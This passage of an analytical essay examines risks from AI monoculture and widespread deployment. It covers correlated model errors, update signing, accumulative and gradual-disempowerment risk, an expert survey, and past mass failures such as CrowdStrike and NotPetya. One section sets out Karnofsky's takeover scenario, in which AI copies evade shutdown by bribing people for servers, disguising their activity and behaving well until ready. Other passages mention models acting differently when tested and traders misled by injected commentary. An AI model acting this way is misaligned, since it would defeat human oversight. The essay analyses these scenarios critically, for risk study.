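Geer and his colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government. They thought this would deal with the monoculture risk, but the table suggests it would deal with only part of it. Moving from one system to two halves the number of locks that a single failure disables, but lowers the standard deviation by only 29%, because either system might fail. Still, a country with half its hospitals working can move patients to them, so the difference between losing half and losing all may matter more than these figures suggest. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Geer listed only two kinds of cyber risk that threaten a whole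 nation. One is the failure of a service that is a single point of failure by design, and the other is a cascade through services that are essential or merely widespread.

Today a bank, a clinic and a school might buy software from three different companies that all send requests to the same AI model. The customers may not know that they share it. This is now commonly called *monoculture* too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each organisation and still leave society worse off.

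The variety of devices, makers and models limits how far some faults can spread. A bad update from one thermostat company, for example, can't alter a competitor's thermostats. Variety may protect less against mistakes made by AI models, because different models often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

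The comparison with random choice is a little unfair, because some wrong answers are tempting and two good students who have never met may choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of monoculture a researcher finds depends on what the researcher counts as independence, and on which models and questions the study includes. But a second model that fails on the same questions is a poor backup, whether the cause is similar training or hard questions.

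Backup software improves reliability less when it fails in the same cases as the software it backs up. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and checked which tests each program failed. If two programs each fail ten of 100 tests independently, they should share about one failure. Programs by different models shared far more failures than chance predicts. When five programs by different models voted on each answer, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. Five programs by the same model achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures.

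Human programmers have the same weakness. In a classic experiment that Nogueira and colleagues cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately by different people often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton that still found useful gains from combining programs whose failures weren't independent. But a vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

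Two common practices could make AI systems more alike. Companies often build a small model by *distillation*, training it on the outputs of a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the large model's exploitable defects can pass to every small model made from it. Companies also use AI to write, defend and test software. If one model does all three, it tends not to look for the flaws it tends to leave in, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

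### When better models make a worse crowd

It would be natural to expect the problem to shrink as models improve, since better models make fewer mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a reason to doubt this. They split each AI agent's behaviour into a part that corrects errors in the system and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they cancel out as more agents join. If they are correlated, the variance of their average is

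(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder. This is the formula for the locks again, divided by *N*² and with σ² in place of *p*(1 − *p*). The first term shrinks as *N* grows. The second doesn't, so adding agents can never bring the variance below ρσ².

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 stock-trading scenarios and found that the floor was about half the variance of a single model. More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated remainders, but whether a pair had the same maker made no significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would provide.

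They then put AI traders into a simulated market. With accurate information, replacing random traders with AI ones brought the price closer to the asset's true value, and adding more AI traders brought it closer still. They then gave every AI trader the same eight pieces of commentary in each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the level with random traders alone. Part of the effect came from the traders following instructions in the commentary, and a real trading firm might filter such material. But the commentary misled the whole market without any change to the traders' software. When AI models direct devices, text that the models read can likewise change how many devices behave at once, without an update.

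Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend shared algorithms against several complaints, mainly in hiring. They argue that an applicant rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by every other firm using the same algorithm, because the top candidate can take only one job and the runner-up gets the next. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether the firms use one algorithm or many. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct in one algorithm than in the interaction of ninety.

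Their reply works because the number of jobs limits the number of people who can lose out. No such limit applies to how many locks, cars or pumps can fail. A fault in one car doesn't make the next one safer, and all of them can fail at once. Hedden and Raghavan's point about correction still applies to devices, since one shared fault is easier to find and fix than a thousand different ones.

### What signatures and hardware can prevent

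Makers have a good defence against strangers who send false updates. The maker uses a secret number, called a private key, to sign each update digitally, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. The device refuses any update that fails the check, including a genuine one that someone has intercepted and altered.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is any good. If the company signs a file without noticing a programmer's mistake, every device will accept the file as genuine. The same happens if an intruder, or an AI agent with the right permissions, slips code into the file before the company signs it. Signing reduces the number of people who can change a million devices, perhaps to a handful, but those people can still change all of them. It also wouldn't have stopped the misleading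 commentary in the trading experiment, which reached the models as ordinary text.

Hardware limits, such as a refrigerator's lack of arms, are more dependable, and even Zenil accepts that they would apply to a reprogrammed dishwasher. Engineers can also add such limits on purpose. For example, a boiler can have a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, and no thermostat program can keep it shut. This suggests that connected devices should have their most important protections where no software update can change them.

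The rule is hard to follow when the useful function and the dangerous one need the same actuator. A car, for example, needs brakes and steering that are strong enough to hurt people. On 18 February 2026, Michael Wooldridge, a professor at Oxford, gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), titled "This is not the AI we were promised". RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) describes his argument that commercial pressure to release products quickly will lead to a disaster, and one of his examples is a deadly software update for self-driving cars. He worries that such an event could permanently damage public trust in AI. It could happen even if the update were signed and no AI system had a hostile purpose.

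A careful carmaker can send an update to a few hundred cars first and wait. This catches faults that appear quickly, but a trial in June may miss one that appears only on icy roads.

### Repairing everything at once

A network that spreads a fault to many devices can also deliver the repair. In February 2023 Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" software might cause crashes, partly because of how it behaved at intersections. According to Fortune (2023), Elon Musk complained that "recall" was the wrong word for an update sent over the air. He had a point, since a mechanical fault in as many cars would have meant more than 360,000 visits to a garage, and some owners would never have gone. For faults that people find early and that do little harm in the meantime, the ability to reprogram devices remotely is probably a large net gain in safety.

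Updates help less when the harm can't be undone. An update can correct a car's braking, but it can't bring back people the car has already killed. The device must also be working well enough to receive the update, and an earlier faulty update may have stopped it from connecting to anything.

Many devices never get security fixes. Vice's *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm* describes video recorders whose makers had no way to patch them, so criminals could still exploit a flaw a year after it was discovered. A device that can't be updated is safe from bad updates, but it keeps every flaw it was sold with. Owners of routers and kitchen appliances often never update them. Some appliances now update automatically, as the Samsung refrigerator can with its apps. Automatic updates fix old flaws sooner but also introduce new ones sooner.

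Geer and colleagues argued that fixing a known flaw in a sufficiently complicated program is likely to introduce an unknown one. Between January and mid-September 2003, Microsoft issued 39 mandatory patches, about one every six days. Some customers prudently tested each patch before installing it, but this left the old flaw unfixed in the meantime.

### Several hundred million copies

Networked devices give a hostile AI system more tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that such a system would not also need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity, though many people assume it would. He imagined AI that could do no more than roughly what a person can do from a computer, and asked how many copies of it there could be.

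Training an AI model takes far more computing than running one copy. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy would then need 10^14 operations a second. With the computing used for training, the company could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run on less computing, so there might soon be billions of them.

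The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would still be 30 million copies.

In this essay Karnofsky assumes, without arguing for it, that the copies would turn against people and cooperate with one another, and he asks who would win. He thinks so many copies would probably find a way to keep running even if people tried to unplug their servers, for example by persuading or bribing people to rent servers for them, or by making a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. If AI systems already operated many of the world's cars, robots and military drones, they would have more ways to defend themselves. He expects companies to give them this control by default, because it is profitable, and he expects hostile systems to behave well in the meantime.

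This is the most direct link from ubiquity to takeover, but the 300 million copies would run in data centres, not on refrigerators and thermostats. Household devices would at most give the copies things to move. Karnofsky also thinks a world with very few AI systems could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped system would have little competition for the world's computers. He quotes Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, who compares such a world to dry tinder waiting for a spark. If that is right, keeping AI out of consumer products would do little to prevent a takeover as long as computing power was easy to get.

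Three hundred million people would never agree on a rebellion, but copies of one model have the same training, so their choices would be much more strongly correlated than people's. Having more copies adds little danger if the model would not join an attack on humanity, but if it would, most of the copies might. As with the locks, the number of copies does not settle how likely the failure is, but it makes the failure much larger if it happens.

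However, models can choose the same wrong answer about Colombian law without cooperating. To act together against people, the copies would need a common goal, some way to recognise and contact one another, and enough secrecy to avoid being stopped. Their similarity could also help defenders, because a test that exposed one copy would be evidence about the rest, unless the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

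Karnofsky's argument therefore supports the takeover claim only for someone who already thinks that AI systems might acquire such a goal. Someone who thinks they won't can accept his arithmetic without worrying about a takeover, but still has reason to worry about a million locks running on one system, because a single bad update could disable them all.

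## The view that fast spread is dangerous even if no AI takes over

People who hold the third view generalise from cases like the million locks. They think takeover is the wrong test of whether a technology's spread is dangerous, because a technology that reaches everybody can do grave or irreversible harm even while it stays under human control, in the sense that somebody has the legal power to stop it.

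Leaded petrol, for instance, did harm even though people never lost control of it. Oil companies chose to add the lead, drivers chose to buy the fuel, and any government could have banned it. In any year after 1923, it would have been true that the technology had not taken over, but that would not have shown it was safe.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by 1936 it made up about 90% of the American market. By the 1970s nearly all the petrol in the world contained lead. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and workers died making the additive in 1924, but the industry argued that the small amounts in exhaust were harmless. Researchers found strong evidence that everyday exposure lowers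 children's intelligence only in the 1970s. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol that decade and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or between two and three points each.

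Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. Unlike the gases in earlier refrigerators, they were neither toxic nor flammable, and manufacturers put them into refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. By the early 1970s, factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, and a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

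Both chemicals had spread around most of the world before governments acted, and both took decades to remove. They are good evidence that a widespread technology can do harm, but weaker evidence that fast spread is dangerous, because neither spread especially fast compared with software.

AI differs from lead and CFCs in several ways, and only the first is reassuring. A company can quickly withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, whereas nobody can remove CFCs from the stratosphere. But lead and CFCs each did one main kind of damage by one route, which scientists could measure in blood or in the air. AI could do many kinds of damage at once, mixed up with the effects of other changes in society. Lead and CFCs also had good substitutes, so most drivers and refrigerator owners hardly noticed the change. It is hard to imagine a substitute for AI that does everything useful and nothing harmful.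 Only a small number of companies made CFCs, while anyone with a suitable computer can copy an open-weight model.

### How much difference speed makes

Suppose that the share of people using a technology rises steadily from nobody to everybody over *D* years, and that its harm takes *L* years to come to light. By then the total exposure, counted in years of use by the whole population, is

*L*²/(2*D*) if *L* is less than *D*, and *L* − *D*/2 if it is more.

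If the harm takes ten years to notice, a technology that needs 40 years to reach everybody has by then reached a quarter of them, and the average exposure across the whole population is 1.25 years. A technology that needs only five years has reached everybody, and the average is 7.5 years, six times as much. If the harm takes 50 years to notice, the averages are 30 and 47.5 years. Faster spread then increases exposure by only about 60%, because both technologies had reached everybody at least ten years before anyone noticed the harm.

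Fast spread can also reveal a harm sooner, because a rare side effect shows up earlier among a million users than among a thousand. But having more users doesn't help when the harm takes time to develop, as with the effects of ten years of use on a child. Speed therefore matters most for harms that take a few years to appear. If a harm appears within days, cautious makers can stop early, and if it takes generations, even a slow technology will be everywhere by then.

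### Small harms that add up

People who write about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects, usually picture one decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an alternative, *accumulative risk*, in which many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which people can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

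A disturbance begins, perhaps as a bug in one AI model, and spreads to whatever depends on that model. Other systems build on the faulty output and enlarge the error, or feed it back to where it started. Past some critical threshold, a small further disturbance abruptly changes the state of the whole system. Disturbances can also be political. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, with each round weakening democracy.

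She sets her main scenario in 2040, when even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over a vast network. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, criminals have assembled household devices into networks to attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and news have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. AI failures spread to health care and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

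Kasirzadeh's general argument is that a modest disturbance can bring down a weakened society, but much of the harm in this scenario comes from the trigger itself. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for any society. The scenario supports her hypothesis only if a world without the earlier damage would survive the same attack. It assumes this, which is plausible, since people with savings and a government they trust cope better with a blackout.

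Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a more familiar example in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Nuclear war is a decisive risk, because a few people control the weapons and could start it deliberately. She calls financial crises *aggregative*, her word for accumulative. No powerful bank plans them. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules.

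This can hide the danger. Suppose ten banks hold $10 billion each in reserve, and a bad year costs them $25 billion in total. They can cover the loss if they lend to one another. If each cuts its reserve to $3 billion, they have $30 billion together and can still cover it, so a regulator who counts bank failures sees no change. If each cuts its reserve to $2 billion, the same bad year leaves them $5 billion short. Similarly, a country could go for years without a serious AI accident while becoming steadily less able to survive one.

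Vredenburgh adds that this kind of danger could remain even if AI stopped improving, because it comes from the use of AI throughout connected institutions. Accumulative risk therefore depends mainly on how widely AI is used. Rapid spread makes it worse when new disruptions arrive before people have recovered from earlier ones. In the 2040 scenario, for example, AI replaces workers too quickly for them to find other work.

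### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that needs no triggering event. The paper observes that people influence large institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them in order to function. A café serves coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. A government that wants taxes and soldiers has reason to keep its citizens educated and reasonably content, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse to shoot.

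If AI comes to do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue and run the security forces, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that does the same falls behind its rivals. People might keep getting richer while their influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to meet their basic needs.

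Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state could not solve the problem just by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Their main historical evidence is the *rentier state*, which gets its money from oil or a similar source and can ignore its citizens more easily than a state that relies on their taxes. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Norway also still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so it does not show what would happen if a state did not need their taxes or their work.

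The power of retired people is hard to explain under this theory. They do little paid work, yet they are a powerful group in many democracies because they vote and own property. Explicit influence can evidently survive the loss of economic usefulness, at least while pensioners have working relatives and workers expect to retire. The main uncertainty in the argument is whether it would survive if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position.

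Gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI spreads slowly, but it requires AI to replace people in most of the economy, government and culture, not just to be used there. If everybody in a country uses AI and still has a job, people there have not lost influence in this way. Speed matters mostly to the cultural part of the argument. People slowly develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as a suspicion of spam email. If AI produces new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them, these antibodies will always be out of date.

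### People who supply the goals

The usual argument that AI could take over requires a system that can make long plans and understands what it could do with power. People can already do both, so a person with bad intentions may need only a very capable AI that follows instructions. The makers of the Stuxnet worm, which damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the attack over several years. The worm carried out their plan without having any aims of its own.

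AI could give such help in far more fields than a single piece of malware can. Kasirzadeh cites an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether drug-discovery software could find poisons. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making a nerve agent takes materials and skills that software doesn't provide. But they got these results without an AI that had bad intentions, by telling an ordinary tool to look for harmful molecules instead of avoiding them.

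If a small group used AI to rule permanently, that would not count as an AI takeover, but the people living under it would have little reason to care whether humans or an AI held power.

A powerful group that already has a capable model can misuse it even if the technology spreads no further. Wide access adds the danger of misuse by individuals. Suppose one person in ten million would use a tool to kill as many people as possible. There would probably be no such person among 1,000 users, but about 100 among a billion. Most of the 100 would lack the skill or the materials, and a company running the model could refuse their requests and close their accounts. The publisher of an open-weight model can't do that. Speed matters because a new tool may reach attackers before defenders have used it to find their own weaknesses.

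### When stopping costs too much

A firm might begin by letting AI prepare its accounts while clerks check them. After two years it stops hiring junior clerks, and after ten the last person who can do the job without AI retires. The manager can switch the system off at any point, but by the eleventh year doing so might close the firm, whereas in the first it would have caused only an afternoon's inconvenience.

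Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can start before AI is good enough to do the work, because people stop training for jobs they expect it to do. They also say that one person can't easily opt out once everybody else has changed, and compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. In an October 2026 essay, *Will AI Harm Us? Part 2*, Skorburg argues that harm from AI is more likely to come from this rebuilding of work around it.

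Early choices can also last a long time for reasons that have little to do with their merits. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges. In 1846 Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over track width, and most of the country's trains still run on the width it chose.

The danger of depending on a technology is that people may have to live with defects they discover later. Leaded petrol was a mild example. Some older engines relied on the lead to protect their valves, which was one reason garages kept selling the fuel after people knew about the damage it did. Dependence is not harmful in itself, since cities depend on electricity and are much better off for it.

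Dependence on AI comes more from how widely and how long it is used than from how fast it spreads. Slow adoption may even deepen dependence, because old skills have more time to disappear, while a firm that switched last month can easily switch back. But if adoption is so fast that every firm switches within a year, none will still be using the old method for comparison when problems appear, so nobody will be able to tell how many of the problems AI caused.

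### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to compare dangers of this kind with others. They used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed the three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

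The study covered 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. The experts rated only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies added no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

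| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

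The table shows the five most severe risks. Without new protections, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with pragmatic protections, they gave all 24 at least a 5% chance, and they gave more than 10% to three of the risks in the table, to environmental harm, and to inequality and unemployment. AI misalignment, the risk closest to takeover, fell from 17% to 9%. The experts therefore thought that several dangers that need no takeover were at least as likely as misalignment to be catastrophic in the near future.

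The results support worries about misuse better than worries about dependence. The category of overreliance and unsafe use ranked only 20th in severity, but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. It mainly covers people trusting AI too much, rather than a whole industry losing the ability to work without it. Gradual disempowerment could also take much longer than five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may have made security disasters easier to picture than slow social change.

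There are reasons to be cautious about these probabilities. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they had no record as forecasters. In other research, specialists have given much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records have. The financial threshold is also fairly low. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and the United States recovered. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they did not ask for a combined estimate. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the figures as if the risks were independent, which for 18 risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

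### Whether people would recover, or notice in time

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, so a sceptic can argue that the harms in this section are ordinary harms on a large scale. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is much more tightly connected than before, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most of these recovered within a few years, so her examples don't show that accumulated harms could end civilisation.

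The third view can be right even if society recovers, because the harm can still be irreversible for millions of people. Leaded petrol, for example, permanently damaged the brains of young children in America, even though American society has recovered from it.

The thresholds are a weaker part of the theory. Kasirzadeh says that working out their values is beyond the scope of her paper. The time axis of her graph has no particular units, and its line zigzags to allow for partial recoveries. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with almost any history, because if society copes with its problems, one can always say it has not reached the threshold yet. Butler's forecast about machines had the same weakness.

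A threshold can exist even if it is hard to measure. The banking system had one before 2008, and few people knew where it was. Since then, central banks have made more use of stress tests to calculate whether a bank could survive a given shock, and Vredenburgh wants something similar for society's vulnerability to AI. A hospital could turn off its AI systems for a day and count the tasks its staff could no longer do. Ecologists have also found that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If AI is reducing resilience, recovery from comparable failures should take longer as AI use grows, and researchers could check whether it does.

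Jedlička makes a different objection, that people would resist these changes. He thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out resistance and conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, so people everywhere would be unlikely to lose influence in the same way.

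This is a good reason to doubt any single smooth path to disaster, though Jedlička somewhat overstates what the other side leaves out. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and argues that society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage builds up. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but fear that a state with advanced AI could detect unrest and stop it early. The machine-breakers' resistance also had little lasting effect on the spread of machines, and a violent conflict over AI could itself do grave harm.

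Vredenburgh gives two reasons why correction might come too late. People often tighten the rules after an accident, but a system that is losing resilience may have no serious accident until it is close to collapse. Caution beforehand is difficult too, because each decision looks harmless. One more AI system in one more hospital department brings a clear benefit and adds almost no risk, so a careful official approves it, and then approves the next for the same reasons. The official would see the danger only by considering all the decisions together, and there is no rule for how many to consider at once.

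The ozone layer is perhaps the best example of a society correcting course, but it also shows the part luck can play. Jedlička himself warns that past escapes do not guarantee future ones. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers could have based their chemicals on bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He said an ozone hole would then have covered the whole world in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

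## What happened when many connected machines failed together

Connected machines have failed together on a large scale since at least 1988. The table compares five cases. The figures for Slammer come from *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), and those for Mirai come from *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues). The machine count for the failure at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, is Microsoft's estimate in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), and the timings come from CrowdStrike. The numbers for the Morris worm and NotPetya are rougher.

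| Event | Machines reached | Time to spread | What the machines had in common | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | about 6,000 | mostly overnight | two makes of computer running similar versions of Unix | a few days |
| Slammer worm, January 2003 | at least 75,000 | ten minutes for over 90% of vulnerable machines | a flaw in Microsoft database software | many sites blocked the traffic within an hour |
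| Mirai, from August 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | 20 hours for the first 64,500 | factory-set passwords | about 100,000 still infected after seven months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | no reliable total, but 49,000 at one company | hours | a Ukrainian accounting program, then shared company networks | ten days at that company, longer at some others |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million | 78 minutes | Windows and the same security software | within eleven days, about 99% as many Windows computers online with the software as before |

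In each case the machines shared a weakness, as the locks did in the correlation example, and most of them failed within hours or days of one another. The cases differ in whether anyone meant to do harm.

### Worms, a stolen update and an honest mistake

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, apparently did not mean to damage anything when he released his worm. But he set its copying rate too high, and machines slowed to a halt as copies piled up. A friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but it had clogged the network, and they arrived too late to help much. The figure of 6,000 comes from a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of the 60,000 or so computers then online. American government auditors could only estimate that the damage was between $100,000 and $10 million.

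Slammer spread much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate one copy would become 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds, but the copies soon slowed one another down by competing for the same network capacity. Many owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released about six months earlier. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything either, but it sent so much traffic that airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. Blocking the traffic relieved the networks, but by then the worm had reached nearly every machine it could infect.

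Mirai took over household devices, mainly security cameras, video recorders and routers. Their variety gave little protection because so many shipped with a standard login. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the passwords in Mirai's code to 84 kinds of device or maker. Owners might notice nothing, because the criminals used the devices to flood other people's websites with traffic. In October 2016 one such flood hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and for parts of a day many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, but the camera could be reinfected until somebody changed the password. After Mirai's author published the code, rival groups ran their own versions, so probably no single group controlled all 600,000 devices.

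NotPetya came closest to the stolen update channel in the thermostat example. In June 2017 attackers took over the servers that sent updates for M.E.Doc, a program many companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military. The malicious update scrambled the files on a computer and then spread to others on the same company's network. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and for ten days its staff did much of their work by hand. It recovered partly by luck, because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the one server that still held an intact copy of the records its network needed to recognise users. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

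The CrowdStrike failure was accidental. The company's Falcon software watches for signs of intrusion, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. Falcon uses AI for some of this work, but the faulty file belonged to a separate part that follows ordinary rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of file listed 21 pieces of information to check, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every file of that type accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read it. CrowdStrike's tests also accepted anything there, so they missed the mismatch. On 19 July 2024, a new file required a particular value in the 21st position. The software tried to read a value that did not exist, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer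 crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This prevented further crashes but could not revive computers that had already gone down, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. By 24 July, the number of Windows computers online with Falcon was back to more than 97% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Meanwhile, airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, and hospitals called off operations, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found network disruptions that coincided with the update at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which it had data, or about a third. The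 timing does not prove that the update caused every disruption, but coincidence is unlikely to explain so many.

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers. Their failure mattered because airlines, hospitals and emergency services had bought the same product. A technology can therefore be far from ubiquitous and still disrupt a whole country if its few users are the organisations everybody else depends on.

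NotPetya and the CrowdStrike file both arrived as updates from a supplier that customers trusted, so intent made little difference to how they got in. It mattered more for recovery. CrowdStrike's engineers knew what they had sent and published repair instructions, and customers' files were still intact, whereas NotPetya's makers had set out to destroy the files. The Washington Times (2024) reported that House lawmakers put business losses from the CrowdStrike failure at more than $5 billion. That imprecise figure is about half the estimate for NotPetya, which is also imprecise, even though the CrowdStrike file probably crashed many more computers.

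### Cars and wind farms

Nearly all of these machines were computers or small electronic devices that could not hurt anyone directly. Cars and power equipment can hurt people, but they have been involved in fewer and milder cases so far.

In October 2025 Jeep sent a faulty over-the-air update to some Wrangler 4xe hybrids. Owners reported that their cars lost power on the road, some at motorway speed. Jeep withdrew the update and sent a fix within days. That was quick compared with the recoveries in the table, but a car that loses power in fast traffic can kill somebody within seconds.

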